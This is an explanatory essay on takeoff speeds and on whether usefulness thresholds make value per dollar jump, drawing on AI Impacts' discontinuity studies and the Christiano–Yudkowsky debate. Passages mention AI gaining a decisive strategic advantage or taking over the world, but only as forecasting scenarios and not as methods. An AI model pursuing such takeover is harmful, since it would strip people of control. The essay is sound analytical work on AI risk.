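# Whether a threshold in usefulness makes value per dollar jump, and what equilibrium has to do with it

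## The question and the terms it depends on

Technologies usually improve a little at a time, but a small improvement can open up a new use. If a boatbuilder adds a few miles of range each year, little changes for the owner until the boat can reach the next island. Then the owner can fish new waters and trade with new people. The example comes from *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a list of arguments that the research group AI Impacts published in 2018. The group wanted to know whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work, would arrive abruptly.

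A usefulness threshold is a level of capability at which a product becomes far more valuable because it can serve a new use. AI Impacts calls this a "payoff threshold". Consumer goods have such thresholds too. According to One Useful Thing's *Gradually, then Suddenly*, digital cameras remained a niche product until their resolution roughly matched that of a Polaroid.

In the year the boat first reaches the island, its range has grown by a few miles, just as it did the year before, but its usefulness has jumped. It is much less clear whether its usefulness per dollar has jumped too, because the builder may now charge far more for the boat, or people who foresaw that it would reach the island may have spent a fortune on getting there. Does crossing a usefulness threshold make value per dollar jump, or do higher spending and higher prices absorb the gain? Two people can agree on every fact about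 the boat and still answer differently, because they count different dollars or look at different moments.

### Jumps and kinks

A discontinuity, or jump, is a single advance that puts some measure of progress far above its past trend. AI Impacts measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, progress had been two units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a field that stands still for a century and then makes a century's expected progress at once has no discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical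 cases, calls jumps of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and anything above that "large". A jump is "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure from it unmistakable.

Measuring jumps in years of progress lets a researcher compare ships with superconductors, but it also makes the size of a jump depend on how fast the field was improving beforehand. A doubling of value per dollar amounts to about 70 years of progress in a field that had been improving by 1% a year, but only an unremarkable two years in a field that had been doubling every two years. The size also depends on judgement, because AI Impacts' researchers decide by eye whether past progress looks like a straight line or an exponential, and when a new trend has begun.

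Land speed records show how much that judgement can matter. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years when it measured the records against one straight line through the whole history, but it found four, of between 12 and 25 years, when it split the history into several straight lines. The change in the rate of growth is much harder to dispute. Around the time of the first jet-propelled car, the record went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year to rising by 164. A kink is a sudden change like this in a measure's rate of growth, without a jump in its level. A steep kink can soon raise a measure as much as a jump would, but it leaves people some time to notice.

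Recent data on AI contain both a kink and a jump. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's published figures on how poorly its models, before the later stages of training, predict unseen text from the company's own code. The error score had been falling by about 0.022 a year since 2022. From February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, which is a kink. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at test performance. On three of its four measures, the best description was a one-off jump when "reasoning" models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared, followed by progress two to three times faster than that of other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted each measure well, so the jump is less certain than the speed-up.

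An advance can also be a jump on one measure and not appear at all on another. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same prediction error but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that prediction error does not reflect this stage.

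Any measure that starts at zero jumps trivially when it first rises above zero. The number of boat trips to the next island goes from zero to one on the day of the first crossing, and because the earlier rate of progress was nil, the formula gives a discontinuity of infinitely many years. AI Impacts gives the example of a brand of scooter, whose numbers went from zero to one on the first day of production. The group sets such cases aside, but suggests a way to check whether one matters: an important new technology should cause a jump in some broader measure that was already above zero, such as people's ability to turn resources into profit. The boat's owner was already catching fish before anyone reached the island, so one can check whether the catch per day of work jumped after the crossing. Value per dollar is also a broad measure of this kind, so a jump in it would be hard to dismiss as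 an artefact of starting from zero.

### Which dollar

Value per dollar is the benefit of a good divided by a cost, and at least three costs could be the denominator. The price paid is the amount the buyer pays. The unit cost is the cost of making one more copy of an existing product. The total cost also includes the upfront cost of the research, development and plant needed before the first sale.

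Suppose an old gun is worth 1 to its owner, costs 1 to make and sells for 1, while a gun that fires above a certain speed would be worth 100. The ratio comes from an example AI Impacts uses to argue that spending absorbs the gain. The total cost of each fast gun, including its share of the upfront cost, would be 1,600 in year 0 and halves every year, reaching 100 in year 4 and 50 in year 5. A manufacturer brings the gun out in year 5, when the unit cost is 2 and each gun's share of the upfront cost is 48. No rival can make one yet, so the manufacturer charges the full 100.

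| Cost counted | Old gun: value per dollar | Fast gun: value per dollar | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price paid | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 100 ÷ 100 = 1 | none |
| Unit cost | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 100 ÷ 2 = 50 | fiftyfold |
| Total cost per gun | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 100 ÷ 50 = 2 | twofold |

A buyer gets the same value per dollar as before. An accountant who counts only the factory's running costs finds a fiftyfold improvement, and an investor who also counts the cost of the factory and the research finds a twofold one. All three results are correct for the same gun; they differ in which costs they count. The investor's figure also depends on sales, because the upfront cost is spread over every copy. Twice as many buyers would cut each gun's share of that cost to 24 and raise value per dollar of total cost to nearly 4.

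The same problem arises in measuring real technologies. METR (2026), the evaluation group for which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham wrote, set AI agents to work on speeding up the training of a small language model and measured their progress per dollar. Computing time for the agents' experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. Counting only the cost of running the agents would have made their progress per dollar appear roughly three to ten times as high.

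Sometimes we have data on the benefit but not on the spending. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave selected organisations a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search their software for security flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This rise is not clear evidence of a threshold, because Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Epoch AI therefore could not say how much more the new model finds on a fixed budget. The evidence was better for the model's skill at writing attacks that exploit a known flaw, where test scores put it about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

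### Surplus, capture share and equilibrium

The surplus from a good is the gap between what it is worth to the buyer and what it costs to supply, and the price determines how the buyer and producer divide it. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Consumer and Producer Surplus* gives the example of a car sale. The buyer would pay up to $20,000, the seller would accept as little as $15,000, and they settle on $17,200. Of the $5,000 surplus, the buyer keeps $2,800 and the seller $2,200. Haggling over the price moves money between them but doesn't make the car more useful or cheaper to supply.

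A producer's capture share is the fraction of a good's value that the producer can collect as revenue. It can differ widely from the producer's share of the surplus. The car seller collects $17,200 of a $20,000 value, a capture share of 86%, but gets only 44% of the surplus, because most of the revenue covers what the car was already worth to the seller. In the gun example, the manufacturer's capture share is 100%, so the buyer's value per dollar stays at 1.

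Supply and demand determine where a price settles. Texas Gateway, a site of teaching materials, describes a market for tablet computers in which 28 million sell at $80. At $90, buyers would take only 20 million, while manufacturers would want to sell more than 28 million. Unsold tablets would pile up, and sellers would cut their prices. At $80, buyers want exactly as many tablets as sellers offer, so nobody has a reason to change what they do. A buyer who would have paid $90 keeps a surplus of $10.

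The market for tablets is then in equilibrium, meaning that no buyer, seller or investor would gain by changing what they do, given what they know. Including investors makes this a demanding condition. If it is common knowledge that a fast gun could be developed for a tenth of what it would earn, somebody would gain by paying to develop it, and the market is not in equilibrium until somebody does. The phrase "given what they know" matters just as much, because people don't bid up the price of long-range boats to reach an island they don't know exists.

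A market is out of equilibrium while prices, capacity, investment or beliefs have not yet adjusted to a change. Some adjust much faster than others. A shop can change a price overnight, but a factory may take years to build. The same gun can therefore provide different value per dollar at different times. If the manufacturer had first sold it at its unit cost of $2 and the price had later risen to $100, early customers would have received $50 of value per dollar and later customers $1.

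### Where the question arose

AI Impacts took up the question of value per dollar while studying explosives. Its *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) found that the first atomic bombs represented about seven thousand years of progress in explosive power per unit of weight, but no clear progress in power per dollar. Days later, Katja Grace's *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (2015) explained why a group concerned with AI was studying bombs. If AI advances gradually, one can forecast it by watching how fast performance improves or how fast machines replace workers, but these indicators are much less useful if it advances abruptly, so it helps to know early which kind of progress to expect. In a companion post, *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (2015), Grace guessed that progress becomes smoother the closer a measure comes to what people care about.

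The 2018 list of arguments gave eleven reasons to expect a jump near the arrival of AGI, including payoff thresholds. AI Impacts found none of them convincing but called the question open. Grace (2018) announced the list in *Will AI see sudden progress?* and began with what she thought was at stake, which was whether advanced AI would let a small group of people or AI systems take over the world. She thought a takeover was possible without a sudden jump in anything, but less likely.

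AI Impacts named two outcomes that arguably need a large jump. One is a decisive strategic advantage, in which a single party gains a lead so great that no one else can resist it. The other is a single important "deployment", when somebody switches on a system far beyond anything before it. If each system is only slightly better than its predecessor, which rivals already have, such a lead is hard to gain, and people can learn from their mistakes with weaker systems.

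Neither outcome follows directly from value per dollar. An army equipped with the fast gun has an advantage over one without it, even if it paid the full 100 for every gun. Value per dollar matters more for who could gain such a lead. A small group might gain it if a threshold makes capability suddenly cheap. If spending rises to absorb the gain, the leader is more likely to be a government or a very large company, and its rivals will have had a good chance to notice the spending.

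## The case for a jump

According to the argument from payoff thresholds, which AI Impacts reports but does not endorse, smooth progress on an engineering measure, such as a boat's range, does not guarantee smooth progress in what people get out of it, such as economic value. The best support comes from the history of Atlantic crossings, for which researchers have data on both the gradual improvement and the sudden result.

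### The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic

Until the end of the First World War, ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic. Passenger liners had been getting faster in small steps for about eighty years. The largest jump between 1841 and 1909 came when the steamship Oregon set a record in 1884, and it was worth only ten years of progress. Then, in June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland at an average of 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts calculated that this jump was worth about 351 years of progress. Assuming a straight-line trend, that means ships had been gaining less than a quarter of a knot per year.

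Planes had been getting faster gradually before the transatlantic speed record jumped in 1919. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that the Wright brothers' first plane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour in 1903, roughly the record for an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump on AI Impacts' scale. But early planes flew only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing takes about 1,600 miles. Planes gained both speed and range over the next sixteen years, and when they could finally fly 1,600 miles, all the speed they had gained raised the transatlantic record at once.

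The mechanism needs only three smooth curves: the speed of ships, the speed of planes and the range of planes. Until planes can cross the ocean, the record equals the speed of the fastest ship. When they first can, it jumps by the difference between the two speeds, which was about 80 knots in 1919. That gap grew while planes' range was still too short. If planes had been able to cross from the start, the record would have had a kink when they overtook ships, but no jump.

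Once planes held the record for crossing the Atlantic, even large gains in speed produced small jumps. Concorde crossed at 1,035 knots in 1973, and AI Impacts puts that jump at 19 years of progress, because the previous trend was already steep.

### The intercontinental missile

A ballistic missile has to be fast to go far, unlike a plane, which can in principle fly far slowly. The missile's engines burn for only a small part of the flight, and after that it follows the path of a thrown stone. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, an object launched at 45 degrees with speed v travels a distance of v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. To cover a distance R, it needs a horizontal speed of √(gR/2). For 1,600 miles this is roughly 7,000 knots, the figure Grace also gives for the shortest Atlantic crossing.

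A missile's range grows with the square of its speed, so a missile with half the necessary speed would have fallen into the sea after about 400 miles. It would have flown about twelve times as fast as the Lockheed Constellation, an airliner that set a crossing record of 288 knots in 1945, but it would not have affected the record.

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. By Grace's figures, the minimum time for sending a weapon between Moscow and New York fell from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates the missile's speed at about 10,000 knots and the jump at about 500 years. The speed is uncertain, but for the jump to be smaller than a hundred years, the missile would have had to travel at less than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have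 come down within 300 kilometres.

Grace says that none of this made a jump inevitable. If planes had been improving as fast as rockets, they might already have been flying at missile speeds by the time a rocket could cross the ocean. But rockets were improving faster, and the range they needed implied a speed far above the existing record. Anyone who followed both trends could have predicted the jump. A foreseeable jump gives less reason to expect a bargain than a surprising one does, because people can start spending money on it in advance.

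Grace leaves open whether this pattern is common. Of the ten events for which she found clear jumps of more than a century, four came from just three measures of speed across the Atlantic: the flight, the missile, and the telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866. Telegraphs already worked on land, but a cable could not carry messages across the ocean until it reached the other side. The concentration of jumps supports the mechanism, because an ocean is about as sharp a threshold as one can find. It also makes these cases a poor guide to products with no such barrier, where a slightly better version is useful for slightly more purposes.

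### Competing with people

Competition can also create a threshold. A machine may get none of the work while it is slightly worse than the available worker, then all of it once it is slightly better. AI Impacts calls this the human-competition threshold. It requires only that humans currently do most of the work, not that human-level intelligence is special in nature. Few technologies have ever overtaken anything as widespread and important as human labour, so this threshold also gives a reason to expect a jump from AI in particular, which the general argument from payoff thresholds does not.

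Suppose a publisher needs one translator for a book, and a person and a machine would charge the same fee. The machine earns nothing if its translation is 1% worse than the person's, and the whole fee if it is 1% better. A quality gain of about 2% therefore makes the machine's revenue jump, but the publisher's value per dollar barely rises, because the publisher could have hired the person for the same fee and received a translation almost as good. Value per dollar would rise sharply if the machine were also much cheaper, but then some publishers would probably have accepted the slightly worse translation earlier. AI Impacts doubts that there is a single threshold, because people differ in skill and the machine's advantage differs from task to task.

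AI Impacts also describes an argument from "uneven skills". To replace a driver, a car has to be adequate at every part of driving. It may become far better than people at noticing bicycles years before it can handle the hardest part. Bicycle safety could then jump when cars that can replace drivers become common, much as transatlantic speed jumped when planes gained enough range.

This argument assumes that the machine has to replace the person all at once. Often it doesn't, and drivers have long used computers to navigate while steering themselves. A machine's strong skill can therefore be useful before the machine can do the whole job. But some skills are hard to use separately. A computer's speed, for example, is of little use to a human driver until the computer can drive safely.

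### Almost good enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made an influential case for gradual progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world almost as much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, replied to the essay in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepts that a slightly worse system will come first, but denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact.

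Yudkowsky's clearest example is a nuclear pile, the early form of reactor. Each neutron in the pile sets off, on average, some number of new ones. The reaction dies out if that number is below one and grows if it is above one. An engineer would find hardly any difference between a design with a value of 0.999 and one with a value of 1.001, but after 10,000 rounds, a single neutron has on average dwindled to about 0.00005 neutrons in the first pile and grown to about 22,000 in the second. Crossing the threshold produces only a kink, but the growth after it can be so fast that an observer would see a jump. Yudkowsky expects something similar when AI systems become good enough to improve themselves. The pile shows that such behaviour is possible, but not whether AI has a feedback loop of this kind.

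Other examples involve a tool becoming good enough to use. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their successful plane were not planes that flew 80% slower. Yudkowsky says that AlphaFold, an AI system from the company DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins, was not good enough to replace other ways of finding those shapes, but its successor AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start doing so. He says that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, foreshadowed much of what was to come but lay below a "social-transformation threshold". He also thinks that a faster tool can be worthless when something else causes the delay: if designing a vaccine takes a day and getting it to patients takes many months, designing it in an hour hardly helps.

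He also asks where one can find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and now has 10% of Amazon's market value. This is weaker evidence. Amazon's market value depends partly on how many customers it won from rivals, much as the translating machine's revenue did, so it could be ten times a rival's even if shoppers found the two shops nearly as good. (Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about whether investors would have funded the precursor in time.)

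*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* (Bensinger 2018), an earlier post from the same side, suggests where steep progress might come from. It relays Yudkowsky's first comments on Grace's arguments, along with remarks that his MIRI colleague Nate Soares had made separately, not in reply to Grace or Christiano. Soares expected different teams to build systems in different ways, each with its own curve of improvement, and some of those curves to be extremely steep early on. His example was Google's search engine, which improved very quickly as it went from not working to working at least a little. He did not think the main disagreement was about whether a single system makes sudden leaps as it learns. Grace replied that by a discontinuity she usually means one system doing much better than the one before it, and that leaps during training matter only if they lead to such an improvement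 between systems.

The Atlantic flight shows how the two views fit together. Planes were a new system on a steeper curve than ships, as Soares describes, and they produced a discontinuity in Grace's sense. But a steep curve isn't enough by itself. If a new system is useful from the beginning, however poor it is, it enters the record when it matches the old one, and the record then rises faster but doesn't jump. The record jumps only if something keeps the new system out of use until it is well ahead. Limited range kept planes off the Atlantic route in this way. A search engine that doesn't yet work has no users either, but it takes further evidence to show that it was far better than its rivals by the time it gained some.

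### A straight line in the wrong variable

Thresholds make forecasting difficult even when progress is steady. In the comments on the 2021 exchange, Matthew Barnett plotted language models' performance on the Penn Treebank, a standard body of text used to test how well a model predicts what comes next. GPT-3 was only one or two years ahead of the trend, so Barnett wondered why people had found it so impressive.

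The essayist Gwern Branwen replied that the score had nothing to do with GPT-3's impact, and that nobody could have told from the trend what score a model would need to write usable programs or support a large business. Another commenter, Vaniver, said the forecasters had drawn a straight line in the wrong variable, and used revenue to explain the objection. Suppose GPT-3 was the first language model to succeed commercially, and its predecessor, GPT-2, could not have. Revenue would then stay at zero for years and take off shortly after GPT-3 appeared. The test score is related to revenue, because a model with GPT-2's score could hardly have sold as well, but to predict revenue one would have to know in advance which score was good enough to sell.

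Vaniver contrasted this with the board game Go. If one plots the strength of Go programs over the years and marks the level of human professionals on the same scale, one can predict when programs will start to beat them, even though the number of wins may jump. Planes and missiles were like Go, because everybody knew how wide the Atlantic was. With language models, people could see the progress but didn't know where the threshold was.

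Barnett answered that every new product goes from no revenue to some revenue, and that GPT-3's revenue would probably grow smoothly after that. Vaniver agreed, at least for that example. A first sale is one of the trivial jumps from zero that AI Impacts sets aside, so it can't show by itself that value jumped. Barnett also found it suspicious that the smooth quantities were always the easy ones to measure. He cited a study of a Google chatbot in which people's ratings of how sensible and specific its answers were improved almost linearly with its prediction score.

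Some of the quantities that jump can be measured, however. Edouard Harris replied that arithmetic is one. He argued that developers increase the size of their models in large steps, so even a skill that improves smoothly with size can go from nearly absent to half-mastered between one model and the next. Another commenter, RomanS, reported early results from BIG-bench, a collection of about 200 language tasks. Overall scores rose slowly as models grew from ten million to ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and much faster after that. Scores on some tasks went from almost nothing to nearly human level. But many contributors had looked for tasks that existing models could not do, and RomanS accepted that choosing tasks this way could have produced the apparent acceleration.

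The exchange also led to two testable forecasts. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that by the end of 2025 an AI would be capable of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano settled on 8%, and said the trend was too short to extrapolate that far. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. Both men had thought this unlikely, so the result favours Yudkowsky only by a factor of two. It is also evidence about what AI can do rather than what anyone would pay for it.

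### From performance to value per dollar

The same is true of the Atlantic records. To measure passenger speed, AI Impacts looked for the fastest craft that could very probably have carried a living person across, regardless of cost. The flight of 1919 changed little for ordinary travellers for a long time. Air & Space Magazine's *The Dawn of Transatlantic Flight* says the flying boats that later crossed the ocean carried only "a tiny number of the rich and important". Mass air travel began after 1945, and 312,000 passengers flew across in 1950. Shipping companies began to abandon their liner services only in the 1950s, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*. If the flight of 1919 had offered travellers far more for their money, the liners would probably not have kept running for another three decades.

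In the gun example, performance can jump while value per dollar falls. If an army buys the fast gun in year 0, when each one costs 1,600 in total, bullet speed jumps and the value of each gun rises from 1 to 100, but value per dollar of total cost falls from 1 to about 0.06. If the army waits until year 5, when the cost has fallen to 50, bullet speed jumps by the same amount and value per dollar doubles. To infer a jump in value per dollar from a jump in performance, one also has to explain why nobody would buy the fast gun before it became a bargain.

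## The case for continuity: spending rises to meet the prize

AI Impacts' main objection to the argument from payoff thresholds is that when people expect an advance to bring unusually large gains, they should put more effort into it, until the cost of that effort offsets a large part of the gains. If a fast gun is worth a hundred slow ones, for example, somebody should want it long before it becomes a bargain. This would explain why progress might be smoother in economic value than in technical measures such as speed, as Grace guessed.

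In its example, guns currently fire at 100 metres per second. A little extra speed is slightly useful, but a gun that fires at just over 500 is a hundred times as useful as one that fires at just under. The fast gun can sell for a hundred times as much, so manufacturers will put effort into developing it up to the point where it costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce. When the first one goes on sale, its maker earns no great profit and its buyer gets no great bargain, because cost, price and usefulness have all risen together. But speed has jumped by 400, which would be a century of progress if guns had been gaining four metres per second each year.

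A manufacturer willing to spend nearly a hundred on a fast gun only has to do so if rivals can make one too. The manufacturer in the earlier example had no such rivals, so it could wait until the cost fell to 50. With rivals, a manufacturer who plans to wait for 50 will lose the market to one who starts at 70 for a profit of 30, who will lose it to one who starts at 90. Nobody gains by starting before the cost falls to the price of 100. An army that makes its own guns has a reason not to wait even without rivals, because it loses by waiting as soon as a fast gun costs less than the hundred old ones it replaces.

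The same reasoning explains why speed jumps. Suppose engineers could build a gun that fires at 300 metres per second, but it would cost 10 and be worth only 1.2. Nobody would buy it, so the guns in use would go straight from 100 to 500 metres per second, even if engineers could build guns at every speed in between. Buyers pay for usefulness, so usefulness per dollar changes smoothly, even if that requires a jump in the speed of the guns they buy.

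AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument and does not know how well the evidence supports it.

### The best value on offer

A little mathematics shows exactly what the argument proves. Let the old gun have value v and cost c. Let the fast gun have value V and, at time t, total cost C(t). A buyer who wants the most value per dollar chooses whichever gun has the higher ratio, so the best value per dollar on offer is

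B(t) = max(v/c, V/C(t)).

If C(t) falls continuously, then V/C(t) rises continuously. The larger of two continuous quantities is also continuous, because one can overtake the other only when they are equal. So B(t) cannot jump, however large V is, but it has a kink when the two ratios meet.

In the running example, v and c are both 1, V is 100, and C(t) is 1,600/2^t. The fast gun's ratio is therefore 1/16 in year 0 and doubles every year.

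| Year | Total cost of a fast gun | Its value per dollar | Best value per dollar on offer | Speed of the gun worth buying (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 | 1/16 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 800 | 1/8 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | 1/4 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 1/2 | 1 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 1 | 1 | just over 500 |
| 5 | 50 | 2 | 2 | just over 500 |

In year 3 an army would do better to spend 200 on old guns than on one fast gun. In year 4 a budget of 1,000 buys either a thousand old guns or ten fast ones, and both purchases are worth 1,000. If the army switches then, its guns become five times as fast, but the value of its purchases stays the same. In year 5 the same budget buys twenty fast guns, worth 2,000. Value per dollar is flat through year 4 and then doubles every year.

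The fast gun's usefulness affects when the army switches, but not the value per dollar at that moment. If a fast gun were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the army would switch when it cost 1,000, about eight months after the start. If it were worth only 10, the army would wait more than seven years. In each case, value per dollar would be 1 at the switch. Each tenfold increase in the gun's worth brings the switch forward by about 3.3 years.

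All this concerns total cost. Measured by unit cost, value per dollar may still jump in year 4.

The kink is sharp because the army switches completely from one gun to the other. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano describes a gentler version, in which AI output catches up with human output. The two outputs add up, and the total speeds up because one part grows faster than the other. If human output stays at 1 and AI output follows the fast gun's ratio, the total in years 0 to 5 is about 1.06, 1.13, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3. Annual growth rises from 6% to 50% over those years, without a break in the trend at any single moment.

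A continuous curve can look like a jump to people who see it only at intervals. In the online discussion *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, one commenter points out that developers do not release a new cutting-edge system every day. If they release one every two months and the underlying curve is steep enough, each release could be far better than the last. Suppose manufacturers show new guns only at a fair held in odd-numbered years. The army finds nothing worth buying in year 3, and in year 5 it finds a gun that offers twice the value per dollar. But the time between fairs limits the size of these steps. If value per dollar doubles every year, a two-year gap can produce at most a fourfold step.

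### What has to be true

The formula describes the best value that money could buy, but people may not get it. Manufacturers have to know that guns become far more useful above 500 metres per second, and they have to be able to collect most of the value. A manufacturer who could charge only 50 for a fast gun would wait until year 5, and value per dollar of total cost would then jump from 1 to 2.

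Progress is also more likely to be continuous if people are already spending heavily. AI Impacts gives the deliberately silly example of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns. Nobody is trying to make more of them, so their number might shoot up if one rich person took an interest. Christiano's more serious example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, which was widely seen as a leap. He thinks such leaps happen when a field moves from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and even then he puts the gain at only a few years of progress. He expects no such leap in a field where many firms already spend as much as they usefully can. He says his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if spending on research and development went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

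The most demanding condition is that money can buy an early crossing of the threshold, so that a fast gun is available at a very high price before it is available at a moderate one. Suppose instead that no existing steel can withstand the pressure in a fast gun's barrel, and that a suitable steel appears only in year 7. By then engineers have made the rest of the gun so cheap that the whole weapon costs 12.50, though no amount of money could have bought one the year before. The best available value per dollar therefore jumps from 1 to 8. If old guns had been improving by 1% a year, that would be about 200 years of progress at once.

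If the steel had appeared in year 2, there would have been no jump, because a fast gun would still have cost 400 and the army would have kept buying old ones until year 4. A jump occurs only if the barrier lasts past the date when the gun would otherwise have been worth buying, and the jump grows with each further year of delay. Planes' limited range had the same effect on the transatlantic speed record.

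The barrier need not be absolute, either. If a massive research programme could have produced the steel in year 6, but only at a cost of 5,000 per gun, the army would still have refused, and value per dollar would still have jumped a year later. The jump depends on whether anybody could have crossed the threshold earlier for at most 100 per gun, which is all that crossing it was worth. Evidence that a determined government could have had the technology earlier is therefore not enough without an estimate of what it would have cost.

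A sudden fall in cost works in much the same way. Suppose a discovery cuts the cost of a fast gun overnight from 200 to 20. The fast gun's value per dollar rises tenfold, from 0.5 to 5, but the best value per dollar on offer rises only fivefold, from 1 to 5, because the army could already buy the old gun. In general, the best value per dollar cannot jump by a larger factor than the cost falls. So, at least for total cost, a threshold in usefulness alone cannot make value per dollar jump as long as people buy the best value on offer. The cost must also fall suddenly, either from one sum to a much smaller one or from "impossible at any price" to something affordable.

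In computing, such a fall in cost could come from a new algorithm. The commenter who discussed release dates also cites an argument by Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg about "hardware overhang", in which far more computing power is available than a new method needs, so whoever discovers the method can immediately use it to its full potential. In the same discussion, a member of a reading group gives the example of matrix multiplication, a basic operation on tables of numbers, where four successive insights cut one problem from a decade of work to a year, then to a day, then to a second. Someone questions this example in a reply, saying that Strassen's algorithm, the best-known shortcut, is slower than the textbook method for most matrices of reasonable size, including every matrix that anybody could multiply in the 1970s, and that its gains remained small decades later.

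AI Impacts also applies the reasoning of the gun example to the argument that more hardware could cause a jump. On that argument, a bigger brain seems to bring disproportionate gains, and developers could give an AI system a much bigger "brain" by running it on more computers. AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware were such a cheap way to improve a system, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they reached any given level of ability. A jump would require the opportunity to gain from more hardware to appear suddenly, for instance because somebody had found the right algorithm, and AI Impacts knew of no particular reason to expect that. The overhang argument depends on this kind of discovery, so the two sides disagree mainly about how often a single idea changes the cost of something important by a large factor.

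### A slightly worse version, slightly earlier

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. A slightly worse version of something is easier to make, so somebody will usually make it first. If it is almost as valuable, the better version adds little when it arrives.

AI Impacts uses the same idea against an argument it calls "deployment scaling". The argument is that once somebody has developed one AGI, copies will be cheap, so the world could suddenly contain a vast number of them. AI Impacts replies that almost every product, especially software, costs much more to develop than to copy. Yet a new audio player doesn't transform the world when a million people install it, because each copy replaces a slightly inferior player. Cheap copying can make an existing jump more dramatic, but AI Impacts finds it hard to see how it could create one.

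Profit gives people a reason to build a weaker system early. Suppose somebody can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile to raise half as much and train an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", because it would have earned six months of absurd profits. He makes the same argument about military power. If a system would give its owner an overwhelming advantage, a rival could have spent less earlier to gain a fairly large advantage, then used it to take the owner's resources.

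Christiano's investor gets in early by spending less on a weaker product, while the gun manufacturer does it by spending more on the same product. Building a fast gun half a year sooner raises its cost by about 41%. The two arguments therefore depend on different facts. In AI Impacts' example, a gun that fires at 495 metres per second is worth about a hundredth as much as one that fires at 505, so the slightly slower gun does nothing to smooth progress, though heavy early spending still could. If the slower gun were nearly as useful, progress would be smooth even if no amount of money could make the faster one available sooner.

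If Christiano is right, someone watching the industry should also see useful and profitable forerunners on sale before the important product appears. In the gun example, the products on sale don't have to change until year 4, and the warning would come from research budgets.

Christiano comes closest to the gun argument when he discusses sharp thresholds. Some people expect AI to change abruptly when it becomes "universal", meaning that it can keep learning on its own until it reaches any level of ability. He replies that if universality is so helpful, designers will sacrifice low cost, speed and other things to get it as early as possible. The first universal systems would then be slow and expensive. They would be "slightly worse" in the same sense as an early fast gun, which crosses the threshold but costs so much that it is barely worth having.

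He is surprised when research yields something worth much more than it cost, although a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case chosen because it worked well. If people had been spending $1 billion a year on a technology and its annual profit went from nothing to $1 billion, he would not be very surprised, though he suspects they could have sold a cruder version earlier. He would find it "crazy" if somebody spent $1 billion and then took in $100 billion a year. His thesis thus allows income to jump, as long as it does not far exceed what people were already spending.

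Christiano turned the thesis into a testable forecast for the world economy. He expects output to double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% growth a year, doubling takes about 23 years, so even his "slow" path involves an enormous acceleration. The forecast only rules out going straight from ordinary growth to doubling in a year. He was still uncertain, giving a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Scott Alexander's account of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

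Human evolution looks like a strong counterexample. Human brains are much like chimpanzee brains, yet chimpanzees have nothing close to a tenth of our technology. Christiano answers that evolution was never selecting for technology. The traits evolution selects for change gradually, but other traits can change very fast as a side effect. Engineers will be trying to make AI useful, so its usefulness should improve more steadily. In the gun example, people select for value per dollar, and speed is the side effect.

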